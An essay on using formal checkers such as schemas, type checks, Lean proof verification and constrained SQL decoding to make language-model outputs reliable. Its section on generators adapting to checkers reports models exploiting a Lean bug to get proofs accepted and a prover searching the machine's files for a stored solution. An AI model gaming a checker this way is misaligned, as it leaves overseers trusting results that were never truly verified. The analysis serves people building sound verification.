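# Formal checkers as a source of reliability for language-model outputs: schemas, types and Lean proofs

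## What a formal checker is and what passing it means

A formal checker is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of text by fixed rules, without judging how plausible the text looks. Such programs long predate language models. A database engine rejects a query that names a column the database does not have, a compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language, and a proof assistant such as Lean rejects a proof with a missing step. Language models now write many queries, code and proofs, and their mistakes read as fluently as the correct parts. A formal checker can catch some of those mistakes, and which ones it catches depends on the rules and the statement that people give it.

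*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. A language model might answer in prose, advising the user to keep the first occurrence of each number and skip later copies. A person can follow that, but a program working by fixed rules can check almost nothing about it beyond the spelling. The model might instead answer with a line of Python that does the same thing, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`. A program can check whether this line is legal Python and run it on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to get [1, 2, 3, 4]. If someone writes down a condition in a formal language, the program can also compare the result with that condition.

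Lahiri writes such a condition for a user who meant that every number that appears more than once should be removed entirely. Under this condition, a number is in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. The model's line fails because its result still contains the 2. A user who wanted to keep one copy of each number would have written a different condition, and the same line would have passed. The code doesn't show which of these users sent the request.

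The model that proposed the line of Python is the *generator*, and the check does not use the model's confidence. The formal checker is whatever program compares the line with the condition. Python's own parser, which rejects a line with a missing bracket, is a simpler formal checker. The *specification* is the formal statement of the property that an output must have before the checker accepts it, here Lahiri's two-part condition. The *intended property* is what the user wants, which users usually state only in ordinary language. Here, it is that no number with a copy in the input remains and, presumably, that the result has no duplicates. The *specification gap* is the difference between the specification and the intended property. Lahiri's condition has such a gap because it counts occurrences only in the input, so [1, 1, 3, 4] satisfies both halves. A checker that accepted this list would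 commit a *false acceptance*, the acceptance of an output that lacks the intended property, even though it had applied its rules correctly.

### Sound, complete and trusted

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that lacks the specified property, and *complete* if it never rejects an output that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone. As Bertrand Meyer points out in Communications of the ACM, a bank that rejects every card payment lets no fraud through, and a checker that accepts everything never rejects a good case. Achieving both is usually impossible when the property concerns what a program does when it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of this kind.

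Meyer adds that both words depend on what one counts as a violation. Suppose an analyser wrongly reports that some live code can never run. If it only warns programmers about bad style, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If it belongs to a compiler that then deletes the code, it is unsound. (Lahiri applies the two words to specifications instead, and a specification that rejects no correct program counts there as sound, which is close to the opposite usage.)

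One way to work within the limits of Rice's theorem is to make the generator supply a proof along with its output. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) defines a formal proof as one written in a language that a program can read, so that the program can check that the proof establishes the theorem. This makes the checker's job much easier, because it only has to check whether the derivation supplied for this program follows the rules, rather than work out whether an arbitrary program is correct.

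Requiring a proof sacrifices completeness, since a correct program is not accepted until someone finds a proof for it. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic has since replaced, 189 small programming tasks in Lean. On 113 of them, its program passed every test, but the model could not prove the program right or wrong in up to fifty attempts at each. All 113 programs may be correct, so failing to pass a sound checker is weak evidence against an output, even though passing one establishes that the output has the specified property.

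A checker's acceptance is conclusive only if the checker and everything it depends on work correctly. The *trusted base* is all the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for an acceptance to be valid. seL4, for example, is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof about its C code. *What the Proofs Assume* describes its trusted base, which includes about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts, and a proof assistant that checked this particular proof correctly.

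The generator does not have to be trusted. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by one of Lean's developers, recommends a design in which a few thousand lines of code check every step of every proof, and everything else, including the AI, stays outside the trust boundary. The software that searches for a proof can be complicated and buggy, because those few thousand lines still check whatever it finds.

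### Tests, judges and votes

People already have cheaper ways to check what a model writes, and it helps to see where they differ from formal checking.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Strictly speaking this is a formal checker too, with a specification that covers only the inputs in the suite. The trouble lies with all the other inputs. Suppose a bug shows itself on one input in ten thousand. Amrollahi and colleagues work out the chance that the program still passes 1,000 randomly drawn tests:

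(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.905

Good testers choose inputs likely to expose bugs instead of drawing them at random, so the figure illustrates the problem but does not estimate its size. Still, the binary search in Java's standard library had an overflow bug for nearly a decade because no test used an array large enough to trigger it. A proof about a program's behaviour covers every input, including the ones nobody thought of.

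Tests are weaker still when the model that wrote the code also writes them. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, asked three language models for a shop's checkout function with seven rules, two of which contradict each other. Shipping is free from $50, but adding items must never lower the charge. Goods worth $49.99 come to $54.98 with shipping, so adding one cent of goods lowers the bill to $50. Each model noticed the conflict, resolved it in its own way, and wrote between 134 and 745 tests, all of which its code passed. No function could have obeyed all seven rules, so the tests confirmed only that each model's code did what the model had decided it should do. Shashank planted the contradiction, so we cannot infer from this result how often self-written tests mislead in ordinary work.

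A second model acting as judge reads the request and the output and returns a verdict, and no fixed rule determines that verdict. A judge has one advantage over any formal checker because it can assess the intended property directly from the plain-English request, without a formal specification. But the text under review can manipulate the judge, and judges favour the output of their own model, as Shashank notes from earlier work. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) is a set of tasks in which models turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications. In its evaluation, test cases exposed concrete errors in some specifications where the judge found no error.

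Majority voting measures agreement by putting the same question to several models and taking the most common answer. It works well when the wrong answers differ from one another and the right one gets the most votes. But if the models share a mistake, they can all agree on the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which otherwise favours voting, treats such shared mistakes as an error floor that no signal based on agreement can detect.

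Language models often seem to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Those questions covered only one country's law, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The overlap was larger among more accurate models, so using better models won't necessarily make the votes more independent.

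A formal checker can also be wrong, but its errors come from the rules, the specification or the implementation that applies them, and a person can inspect all three.

### How much a check states

Specifications vary widely in how much they constrain. At the weak end is a *schema*, a formal description of which tables, columns, fields and value types exist and may appear. It mostly constrains the shape of an output. A *type* is a label on a value or expression that fixes which operations the language allows on it, so a type checker checks how the parts of a program fit together. A program specification covers behaviour on every input. A theorem can state any claim the logic can express, about programs or about prime numbers. The following specifications show this range for the request to remove duplicates, read strictly.

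| Check | What it covers | A specification for this request | A wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The output's shape | The result is a list of integers | [7, 7, 7] |
| Types | The permitted use of parts | The function takes a list of integers and returns one | A function that returns its input unchanged |
| Program specification | Behaviour on every input | Lahiri's two-part condition holds for every list | A function that writes each surviving number twice |
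| Theorem | A whole claim | For every list, running the function twice gives the same result as running it once | A function that returns its input unchanged |

The table ranks checks by what they can express, but someone can still use the most expressive language to state very little. The theorem in the last row is included as a warning, since it is true of a function that does nothing.

A more useful theorem comes from the essay on the world's software. Claude, working with little human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than one gibibyte (1,024³ bytes). There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. But the theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that copied the data without compressing it.

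A checker needs only the output itself to test it against a schema, or to test a program against the type rules of most languages. The stronger checks further down the table usually also need a proof, which either the generator has to supply or an automatic solver has to find, and the solver may fail.

### The argument in three premises

The case for relying on an accepted output goes like this:

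1. The checker is sound: whatever it accepts has the specified property, under the conditions that the check assumes.
2. The specification captures the intended property: any output that has the specified property has the intended one as well.
3. The output in use is the same output that the checker accepted, and the conditions that the check assumed hold where people use it.

Conclusion: an accepted output, in use, has the intended property.

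I think it is uncontroversial that the conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt must be about a premise. The premises require quite different evidence. Soundness is a question of logic and software engineering about one program, which people can study, rewrite and attack.

Whether a specification captures the intended property depends on what a person meant. Lean's reference manual separates this from soundness, distinguishing whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Shashank calls the first question conformance and the second fidelity. Standard tools decide conformance, at least when they finish. No procedure decides fidelity, because the intended property is described in prose, but a single concrete case can refute it, as [1, 1, 3, 4] does for Lahiri's condition. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) concludes that the verifier should check the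 answer and the human should check the question. The specification only needs to exclude every bad output, so it can be stricter than the user needs, although it will then reject some good outputs.

The premise about use is the easiest to overlook. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, stress that a proof is about a formal model of a system, not the deployed system itself. Their example is the row-hammer attack, which alters memory cells without writing to them. The proof remains valid after such an attack, because it is about a model in which a cell changes only when something writes to it. Often the premise fails for more ordinary reasons. The theorem about the Lean version of zlib doesn't cover compressing a two-gibibyte file, nor does it cover code edited after the proof was completed.

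If the three premises hold and the checker accepts an output, the output has the intended property, whether the model reached it by careful reasoning or a lucky guess, and however confident the model was. The checker does not have to be complete, that is, to accept every good output. A checker that rejects many good outputs wastes effort, but the outputs it accepts are no less reliable.

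## How checking makes an unreliable generator reliable

A language model that usually gets a task wrong can still supply correct answers if a checker rejects nearly all of the wrong ones. The checker has to be better when the model is right less often.

Call one output of the generator a *sample*, and call it good if it has the intended property and bad if it lacks it. Let p be the chance that a sample is good, b the chance that the checker accepts a good sample, and a the chance that it accepts a bad one. The rate a covers false acceptances of every origin, from bugs in the checker to gaps in the specification. Of all samples, a share pb are good and pass, and a share (1 − p)a are bad and pass. So:

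share of accepted outputs that are good = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

When a = 0, this share is 1 for any p and b above zero. Accepted outputs from a generator that is right once in a million samples are then as trustworthy as those from a generator that is right half the time, though they take far longer to produce.

For any other value of a, p matters a lot. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good samples and 5% of bad ones, and a generator produces 100,000 samples each for an easy task and a hard one.

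| | Easy task (p = 0.2) | Hard task (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Good samples | 20,000 | 100 |
| Good samples that pass | 18,000 | 90 |
| Bad samples | 80,000 | 99,900 |
| Bad samples that pass | 4,000 | 4,995 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are good | 82% | 1.8% |

The checker has the same error rates in both columns. But on the hard task there are 999 bad samples for every good one, so even if only one in twenty bad samples gets through, they far outnumber the good ones. The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease. For 99% of the accepted outputs to be good, the checker could let through about one bad sample in 440 on the easy task, but only one in 110,000 on the hard task.

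A false-acceptance rate that is barely noticeable in everyday use can ruin results on the hardest problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence of this from mathematics written in ordinary language, without a proof assistant. Solutions that passed automatic scoring but failed manual scoring were more common on harder benchmarks, and drawing more samples did not eliminate them.

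The value of a depends on the generator as well as the checker, because it is an average over the bad samples that a particular generator writes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with a few tests each, and used a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model's mistakes are in corner cases that a few tests miss.

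*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to conflict with this. It found, on the same benchmark, that programs that passed were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. The formula reconciles the two findings. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o is right on 85% of samples and Vicuna on 10%, and that every correct program passes. Then about 95% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are correct, against 88% of Vicuna's. GPT-4o does better despite its higher a because its p is also much higher.

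### Retries and the option of no answer

When the checker rejects a sample, the obvious next step is to draw another. Suppose the samples for a task are independent and the system returns the first one that passes. Each sample passes with probability s = pb + (1 − p)a, so the chance that at least one of N samples passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a good answer is a product:

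[1 − (1 − s)^N] × [pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)]

The number of tries appears only in the first factor, so more tries make it more likely that the checker accepts an answer but don't change the quality of the accepted answer. The figures below are for the hard task described earlier, first with the checker that accepts 5% of bad samples and then with one that accepts none.

| Tries | Chance of an accepted answer, a = 0.05 | Share of answers that are good, a = 0.05 | Chance of an accepted answer, a = 0 | Share of answers that are good, a = 0 |
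|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 1.8% | 0.09% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 1.8% | 8.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.8% | 59% | 100% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 1.8% | 99% | 100% |

After a hundred tries, the system with the leaky checker nearly always returns an answer, but about 98% of its answers are wrong. The system with a = 0 has usually found nothing after the same number of tries, and "no answer" is then the correct result to report. Comparing the two only by how often they return an answer would therefore favor the leaky checker.

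The share of tasks a model answers is therefore a separate measure from the correctness of its answers, and theorem-proving benchmarks mostly report the share answered. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several models on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam or above. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 of them, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, proved 43 and left 57 unproved. All 133 proofs had to pass the same validator, so the cheaper model's lower score means that it proved fewer theorems, not that its proofs are less reliable.

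Designers deliberately allow for returning no answer. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), a system of cooperating agents for Lean, the loop stops either when the verifying agent certifies a complete proof or when the number of attempts exceeds a set limit. Whether no answer is better than a doubtful one depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a good answer scores 1, a bad one scores −c and no answer scores 0, returning an answer raises the average score only when the share of good answers is above c / (1 + c). At c = 4 the threshold is 80%. The easy task is just above it and the hard task is far below. Stroebl and colleagues scored four models on HumanEval in this way. At c = 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for every model, even with no penalty for computation, and when c was high enough the best number was zero.

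Filtering can also lower the success rate when the checker rejects correct work. In one of Iyengar's data sets, software agents had one attempt to fix each of several hundred bugs, and a language model judged the fixes. Submitting only the fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agents had no second attempt to replace them.

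The formula overestimates how much retries help when p is an average over a whole benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages a 27% success rate on problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct solution for 96% of them. Iyengar computes 61% from the model's success rate on each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

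When tasks differ in difficulty, more tries can also lower the share of a batch's accepted answers that are good, even though that share stays constant for each task. With equal numbers of the easy and hard tasks above and a = 0.05, 67% of the accepted answers are good after one try each. After a hundred tries each, nearly every task has an accepted answer, but only 42% of those answers are good. Stroebl and colleagues saw this in practice. The easy tasks had accepted answers within a few attempts, and the remaining tasks produced more false acceptances.

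A second check of the same output lowers a, the chance of accepting a bad sample, only if it rejects bad samples that the first check accepts. Rerunning a formal checker would normally just repeat its verdict. Language-model judges can disagree with each other, but they share mistakes, as voting models do. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra calls cut it by a quarter.

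### Sending the error back

Independent retries discard the checker's feedback on the failed sample. A compiler reports the line and the kind of error, and a proof assistant also lists the goals that remain to be proved. A *repair loop* adds this message to the model's next prompt, usually along with the failed attempt. This is meant to raise p in the formula from one attempt to the next. The repaired output must still pass the same check, so if a = 0, a proof that needed forty repairs is as good as one that passed the first time.

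Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *APOLLO*, built a repair loop for Lean when the usual method was to have a model write complete proofs, sometimes tens of thousands per theorem, and use only the pass or fail verdict. They had noticed that a failed proof often has a sound outline and breaks in a few small steps. APOLLO keeps the outline and works on the broken steps:

1. The model writes a whole proof, and a set of fixed rules corrects common slips of syntax, such as keywords from an older version of Lean.
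2. Lean compiles the proof. Where a part fails, APOLLO deletes the faulty line or block, or inserts `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It repeats this until the file compiles with gaps in it.
3. Automatic solvers try to fill each gap.
4. Each gap that remains becomes a small theorem of its own, with the facts available at that point as its hypotheses. The model tries to prove it, and the attempts go through the same steps, down to a depth that the user sets.
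5. APOLLO puts the pieces back together and verifies that no placeholder is left in the complete proof.

On one algebra problem, the first attempt by OpenAI's o4-mini left six gaps. The solvers filled four, and one more round with the model filled the other two.

The final step is essential because a file with placeholders compiles with only a warning. APOLLO also abandons an attempt if the model has garbled the theorem statement, since repairing it could mean proving a different theorem.

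Ospanov and colleagues tested the system on 244 competition problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics problems that people had already translated into Lean.

| Model | Without APOLLO | With APOLLO |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64.7% with 25,600 samples | 65.6% with 362 samples on average |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 70.8% with 1,024 samples | 75.0% with 307 |
| Goedel-V2-8B | 84.9% with 128 samples | 84.9% with 63 |
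| o3-mini | 24.6% with 32 samples | 40.2% with 8 |

The sample counts make APOLLO look somewhat more efficient than it is, because many of its samples are proofs of small steps and may be only a line long. The amount of text generated is a fairer measure. It fell from 12.7 million tokens per problem to 179,000 for Goedel-Prover-SFT, and from 4.5 million to 1.3 million for Kimina. The accuracy gain for Goedel-Prover-SFT was about two problems, so for the models trained to write Lean proofs, repair mostly saved computation. It helped o3-mini much more, because that general model could do the mathematics but kept making elementary errors in Lean. APOLLO can do little when the outline of a proof is wrong.

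Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, isolated the effect of feedback by adding parts one at a time to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. They tested it on 100 problems from PutnamBench, which draws on an undergraduate mathematics competition. Independent samples almost never proved the hardest theorems, even with fifty tries. Returning Lean's error messages to the model helped most, followed by having the model keep notes on its earlier failures. Tools for searching Lean's mathematical library helped less. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes one competition problem that independent sampling failed to prove in ten rounds and refinement proved in five, though a single problem is weak evidence.

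### Agents that edit and recheck

APOLLO follows a sequence of steps fixed by its designers, but many newer agents let the model choose the sequence. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes the cycle as the one a human Lean user follows: attempt a proof, look at the error or the remaining goal, search the library for a missing result, edit the proof and check again.

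In h1, a recent Meta system by Moalla and colleagues, a language model edits a single Lean file. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and open goals. The model can also look up existing theorems or test a fragment of proof at any time. When it submits the file, a separate program compares the proof with the original statement and rejects placeholders and added assumptions. After a rejection, another call to a language model summarizes what worked and what failed, and work continues from the current file.

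With GPT-5.5, this loop proved 670 of the 672 theorems in PutnamBench in one run per theorem. Moalla and colleagues left out miniF2F because current models solve nearly all of it. They also compared h1 with a system that plans each proof as a network of smaller lemmas and assigns agents to them. With the same model in both, h1 proved 598 theorems in one attempt each, at an estimated $1.08 per theorem, and the planning system proved 597 in up to four attempts, at $1.47. These are the developers' own comparisons, but they suggest that capable models need less of the scaffolding that APOLLO provided.

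The form of the feedback still makes a large difference. Requena and colleagues' agent has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors. It proved 18 of 100 PutnamBench theorems, while h1 proved 69 with the same model (Gemini 3 Flash) and the same $20 limit per problem.

In a loop of this kind, the model can also retry within a single attempt by dropping one approach and starting another. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, single long attempts with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including the failures. Groups of three shorter attempts needed $202 to match or exceed that rate, though repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets.

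The instructions in h1 tell the model never to give up, even on famous open problems, so a spending limit outside the model decides when the result is "no answer". This is reasonable when the final check is strict, because persistence costs money but can't get a rejected proof accepted. If the check sometimes accepts wrong proofs, persistence also gives the model more time to find one that passes.

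### When the generator adapts to the checker

So far a has stayed fixed while the system retried or repaired, but training can change it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a move from using the verifier only as a filter to also using it as a source of reward. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), for example, the model writes a proof, Lean compiles it, and the reward depends mainly on whether compilation succeeds. Training then makes rewarded outputs more likely.

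Good and bad outputs that pass earn the same reward. On the hard task above, 98 of every 100 rewarded samples would be bad. As training makes these bad samples more common, a larger share of the generator's bad outputs pass; that is, *a* rises.

Suppose the generator learned to reproduce exactly the mixture of outputs that had passed before. On the easy task, 82% of its outputs would be good and the other 18% would be bad but all pass, so a would rise from 0.05 to 1. The accepted outputs would be no worse than before, but the checker would no longer reject anything. Training can also lead the generator to use a trick even on tasks it used to solve, because a trick that passes on many different tasks earns reward more dependably than solving each one.

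Search can have a similar effect without any training. A repair loop keeps changing the output until the check passes, using each error message to avoid what failed. If a bad output that passes is easier to reach than a good one, the loop may well stop at the bad one.

This can happen without any intention to cheat, and it has happened with Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traced at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in older versions of Lean. The developers of h1 found their model using a Lean tool to search the computer's files for a stored solution and added instructions against it. Requena and colleagues have a second language model inspect every proof that compiles, looking for tricks that their fixed checks miss.

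One could object that this defeats the method. People rely on a checker because they don't trust the generator, but a generator is more likely to find the checker's errors as it becomes more capable and works harder to pass. A value of *a* measured on last year's model would be a poor guide to this year's. Iyengar does conclude that users should measure the checker's error rates again whenever they change the generator.

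The reply is that training and search change which outputs the generator produces, while the checker's verdict on any particular output stays the same. If no bad output passes, there is nothing to find. Then a stays at 0 however hard the generator works to pass, and the only way to earn more reward is to produce more good outputs, in a form that the checker accepts. So optimizing against a checker defeats it only where false acceptances exist to be found. (The generator must also be unable to alter the checker, or the verdicts would not stay the same.)

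The reply seems right, but it holds the checker to a much higher standard. If the generator makes its mistakes at random, it may be enough that the checker rarely accepts a wrong output. But if the generator has trained on the checker's verdicts, there must be no wrong output within its reach that the checker would accept. No amount of sampling can establish this. It requires an argument about the checker's rules, which is possible when the checker is formal.

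Even then, the argument about the rules covers only part of a. Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as verifiers without false positives. For a sound checker this is true of the formal statement, but a also counts outputs that pass through a gap in the specification, and Miranda considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof at all. Search can expose these gaps, as when Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on formal versions of open and famous conjectures. It returned short disproofs of several, including the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, which lacked a hypothesis. The disproofs were useful in that project, and people have since corrected most of the faulty statements. If the missing hypothesis had made the statement easier to prove instead of false, the checker would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem.

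Fixing a loophole in a formal checker prevents every later output from exploiting it, but a model trained before the fix may already have learned to rely on the loophole. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available verification in the training reward.

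## Queries and structured outputs checked against a schema

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. A shop might keep its orders in a table called `orders`:

| id | placed_on | total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026-05-03 | 100 |
| 2 | 2026-05-04 | 50 |

and the things people ordered in a table called `items`:

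| id | order_id | category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | book |
| 2 | 1 | book |
| 3 | 2 | book |

The `id` column is the *primary key* of each table, so no two rows in a table may share an `id`. The `order_id` column is a *foreign key*, meaning each of its values refers to the primary key of a row in another table. The first two items therefore belong to order 1. SQL is the standard language for querying such tables. The query `SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders` adds up the order totals and returns 150. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query.

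A database already has a schema to check queries against, so nobody has to write a specification for each new question. But the people who wrote the schema did not know what the question would be, so the check cannot show whether a query answers it.

### From parsing to running

A query can fail at five points.

| Check | A query it rejects | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `SELECT SUM(total FROM orders` | A bracket is missing |
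| Names | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders` | The table has no column `amount` |
| Types | `SELECT SUM(placed_on) FROM orders` | Dates do not add up to anything |
| Permissions | `SELECT total FROM orders` | This user may see sums but not single orders |
| Running | `SELECT 100 / (total - 50) FROM orders` | Order 2 causes a division by zero |

Resolving the names in a query requires the schema as well as the grammar of SQL, which is all that parsing needs. It catches a mistake that language models often make, inventing a plausible column. Sharma, Narayanam and colleagues (2025), in *TTD-SQL*, give the example of a model that correctly wrote `users.Id` in one part of a query but wrote the non-existent `users.UserId` in another. Name resolution also rejects a bare `id` in a query that uses both of the shop's tables, since it could refer to the column in either table.

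How many errors the type check catches depends on the database engine. SQLite, which several text-to-SQL benchmarks use, will add up a column of people's names and return 0. No engine's type check would detect that one column holds euros and another cents if both are numbers.

Running the query catches errors that depend on the data, but only those that occur with the current data. Generated SQL can also delete rows, so a system should run it from a read-only account. An empty result is harder to interpret than an error message. *GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair loop that sends the query back to the model if the result is empty, zero or null. This may catch a misspelt filter value, but zero is sometimes the right answer, and then the loop prompts the model to revise a correct query.

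### Constrained decoding

A system can make most of these checks while the model is still writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Constrained decoding* blocks, at each step, the tokens that could not lead to a valid output:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
2. A separate program, which keeps track of the position in the grammar, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
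3. It sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, so their probability becomes zero.
4. The system picks a token from those that remain, whose probabilities now add up to 1.
5. The program updates its position, and the cycle repeats until the grammar allows the text to end.

Suppose the model has written `SELECT SUM(` and gives `amount` a probability of 60%, `total` 30% and `id` 10%. The schema has no `amount` column, so the mask removes it, and the probability of `total` rises to 75% and that of `id` to 25%.

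PICARD (2021) pioneered this for SQL by running a parser alongside the model and rejecting tokens that broke the grammar. Later tools save time by working out in advance which tokens each state of the grammar allows. Sharma and colleagues' system stores the schema's names as a tree of tokens. When a name has only one possible continuation, such as `Song_` to `Song_ID`, the system fills in the rest without running the model. This made generation up to 20% faster, and the share of queries that ran rose by up to 17.7%.

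The same method works for JSON, a text format made of named fields and values, and for tool calls, in which the model names a function of the surrounding program and supplies its arguments. A schema for reading invoices might require a numeric `total`, a `currency` of either EUR or USD, and a `due_date`. The mask first allows only an opening brace, then only the name of a listed field, and after `"total":` only the characters of a number. For a tool call, the mask first limits the model to functions that exist, then applies the chosen function's schema. The result always parses if the model finishes before reaching its length limit.

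These checks don't compare the output with the invoice, so a total of 1,500 for an invoice of 150 is still valid. If the invoice has no due date but the schema requires one, the model has to make one up, so a well-designed schema allows such a field to be null.

In practice, models produce valid output far more reliably than correct output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested how well models extract information into JSON. Nearly all the models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. Validity still matters, because another program can't read a correct answer in broken JSON. For that reason, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) counts an answer as a success only if it is both correct and valid.

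Masking can also hide an error that a later check would have reported. Suppose a user asks for shipping costs, which the shop's database does not store. An unconstrained model may write `shipping_cost`, and the database rejects the query. With masking, the model has to choose a column that exists, perhaps `total`, and the user gets a wrong number instead of an error. A system that constrains names therefore needs a way for the model to decline.

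### Constraints on how a query uses a column

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) makes column permissions depend on what a query does with the column, whereas permissions usually determine only whether a user may read it. A policy can leave a column public, hide it completely, allow it only in conditions, or allow it only inside `COUNT`, `SUM` or `AVG`. Under the last policy, a query on a salary column can return a department's average salary but cannot list individual salaries.

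The PCC-SQL decoder relies on the fact that the beginning of a SQL query determines whether the next column name will be an output, part of a condition or the argument of a function. It can therefore mask every column that the policy forbids in that position. If no permitted column remains, it discards the query and refuses to answer.

Miyamoto and colleagues tested this on a version of Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, with added policies. Claude Opus 4.5 violated the policies on 20% of the 1,034 questions despite having them in its prompt. Three small open models committed no violations when PCC-SQL constrained their output. PCC-SQL prevents violations by design, but only within the part of SQL that its decoder supports, which excludes set operations such as `UNION`, window functions and `CASE` expressions. It also needs access to a model's token scores, so it does not work through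 an ordinary commercial interface.

A program could provide this guarantee without masking by applying the same rules to finished queries and refusing to run any that break them. Masking increases coverage, the share of questions that receive a permitted query that runs. With Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, coverage was 88.7% under PCC-SQL, compared with 50.2% when the system sent violations back to the model for up to three more attempts.

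The policies themselves have a specification gap. If names are public and salaries may appear only in averages, the rules allow this query:

`SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE name = 'Ann Lee'`

If a query averages salaries over a group of one, the result is that person's salary. Miyamoto and colleagues leave stronger privacy guarantees and attacks that combine several queries as separate problems.

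### Constraints from earlier queries

A constraint can fix much more of the query than its grammar and columns. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025) describes TeCoD, a system that starts from past questions for which an expert has supplied a correct query. It replaces the names, dates and numbers in each query with blanks and stores the result as a template. For each new question, a small language model trained for the purpose decides whether a stored template fits. If one does, the mask makes the main model reproduce the template and choose only the values for the blanks. Otherwise the main model writes the query freely.

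TeCoD prepares the tokens for the fixed parts once and runs the model only for the blanks. In the best case, matched questions took less than half as long. More than half of the queries in one large bank's records would have matched an earlier one.

Jivani and colleagues tested TeCoD on BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases than Spider's. For half of the questions, they ensured that a matching template existed by having a model reword the question and change the constants in its reference query. The figures below are the share of those questions for which the generated query returned the same result as the reference query.

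| Model | Question alone | Three similar examples in the prompt | Instruction to follow the template | Template enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 40.9% | 50.7% | 54.6% | 86.9% |
| Granite-3.1 8B | 40.3% | 62.5% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.8% | 73.9% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| XiYanSQL QwenCoder 14B | 55.7% | 79.9% | 90.4% | 88.1% |

Enforcement helped the weakest model most. The strongest model did slightly better with an instruction than with enforcement, perhaps because it could depart from a template the matcher had chosen wrongly. Enforcing a wrong template guarantees a wrong query, and scores on questions without a matching template fell 3 to 7 points because TeCoD sometimes applied one anyway. Most of the remaining errors on matched questions were wrong values in the right template, such as using 3539 as the account number when the question gave 3 as the account and 3539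 as an amount.

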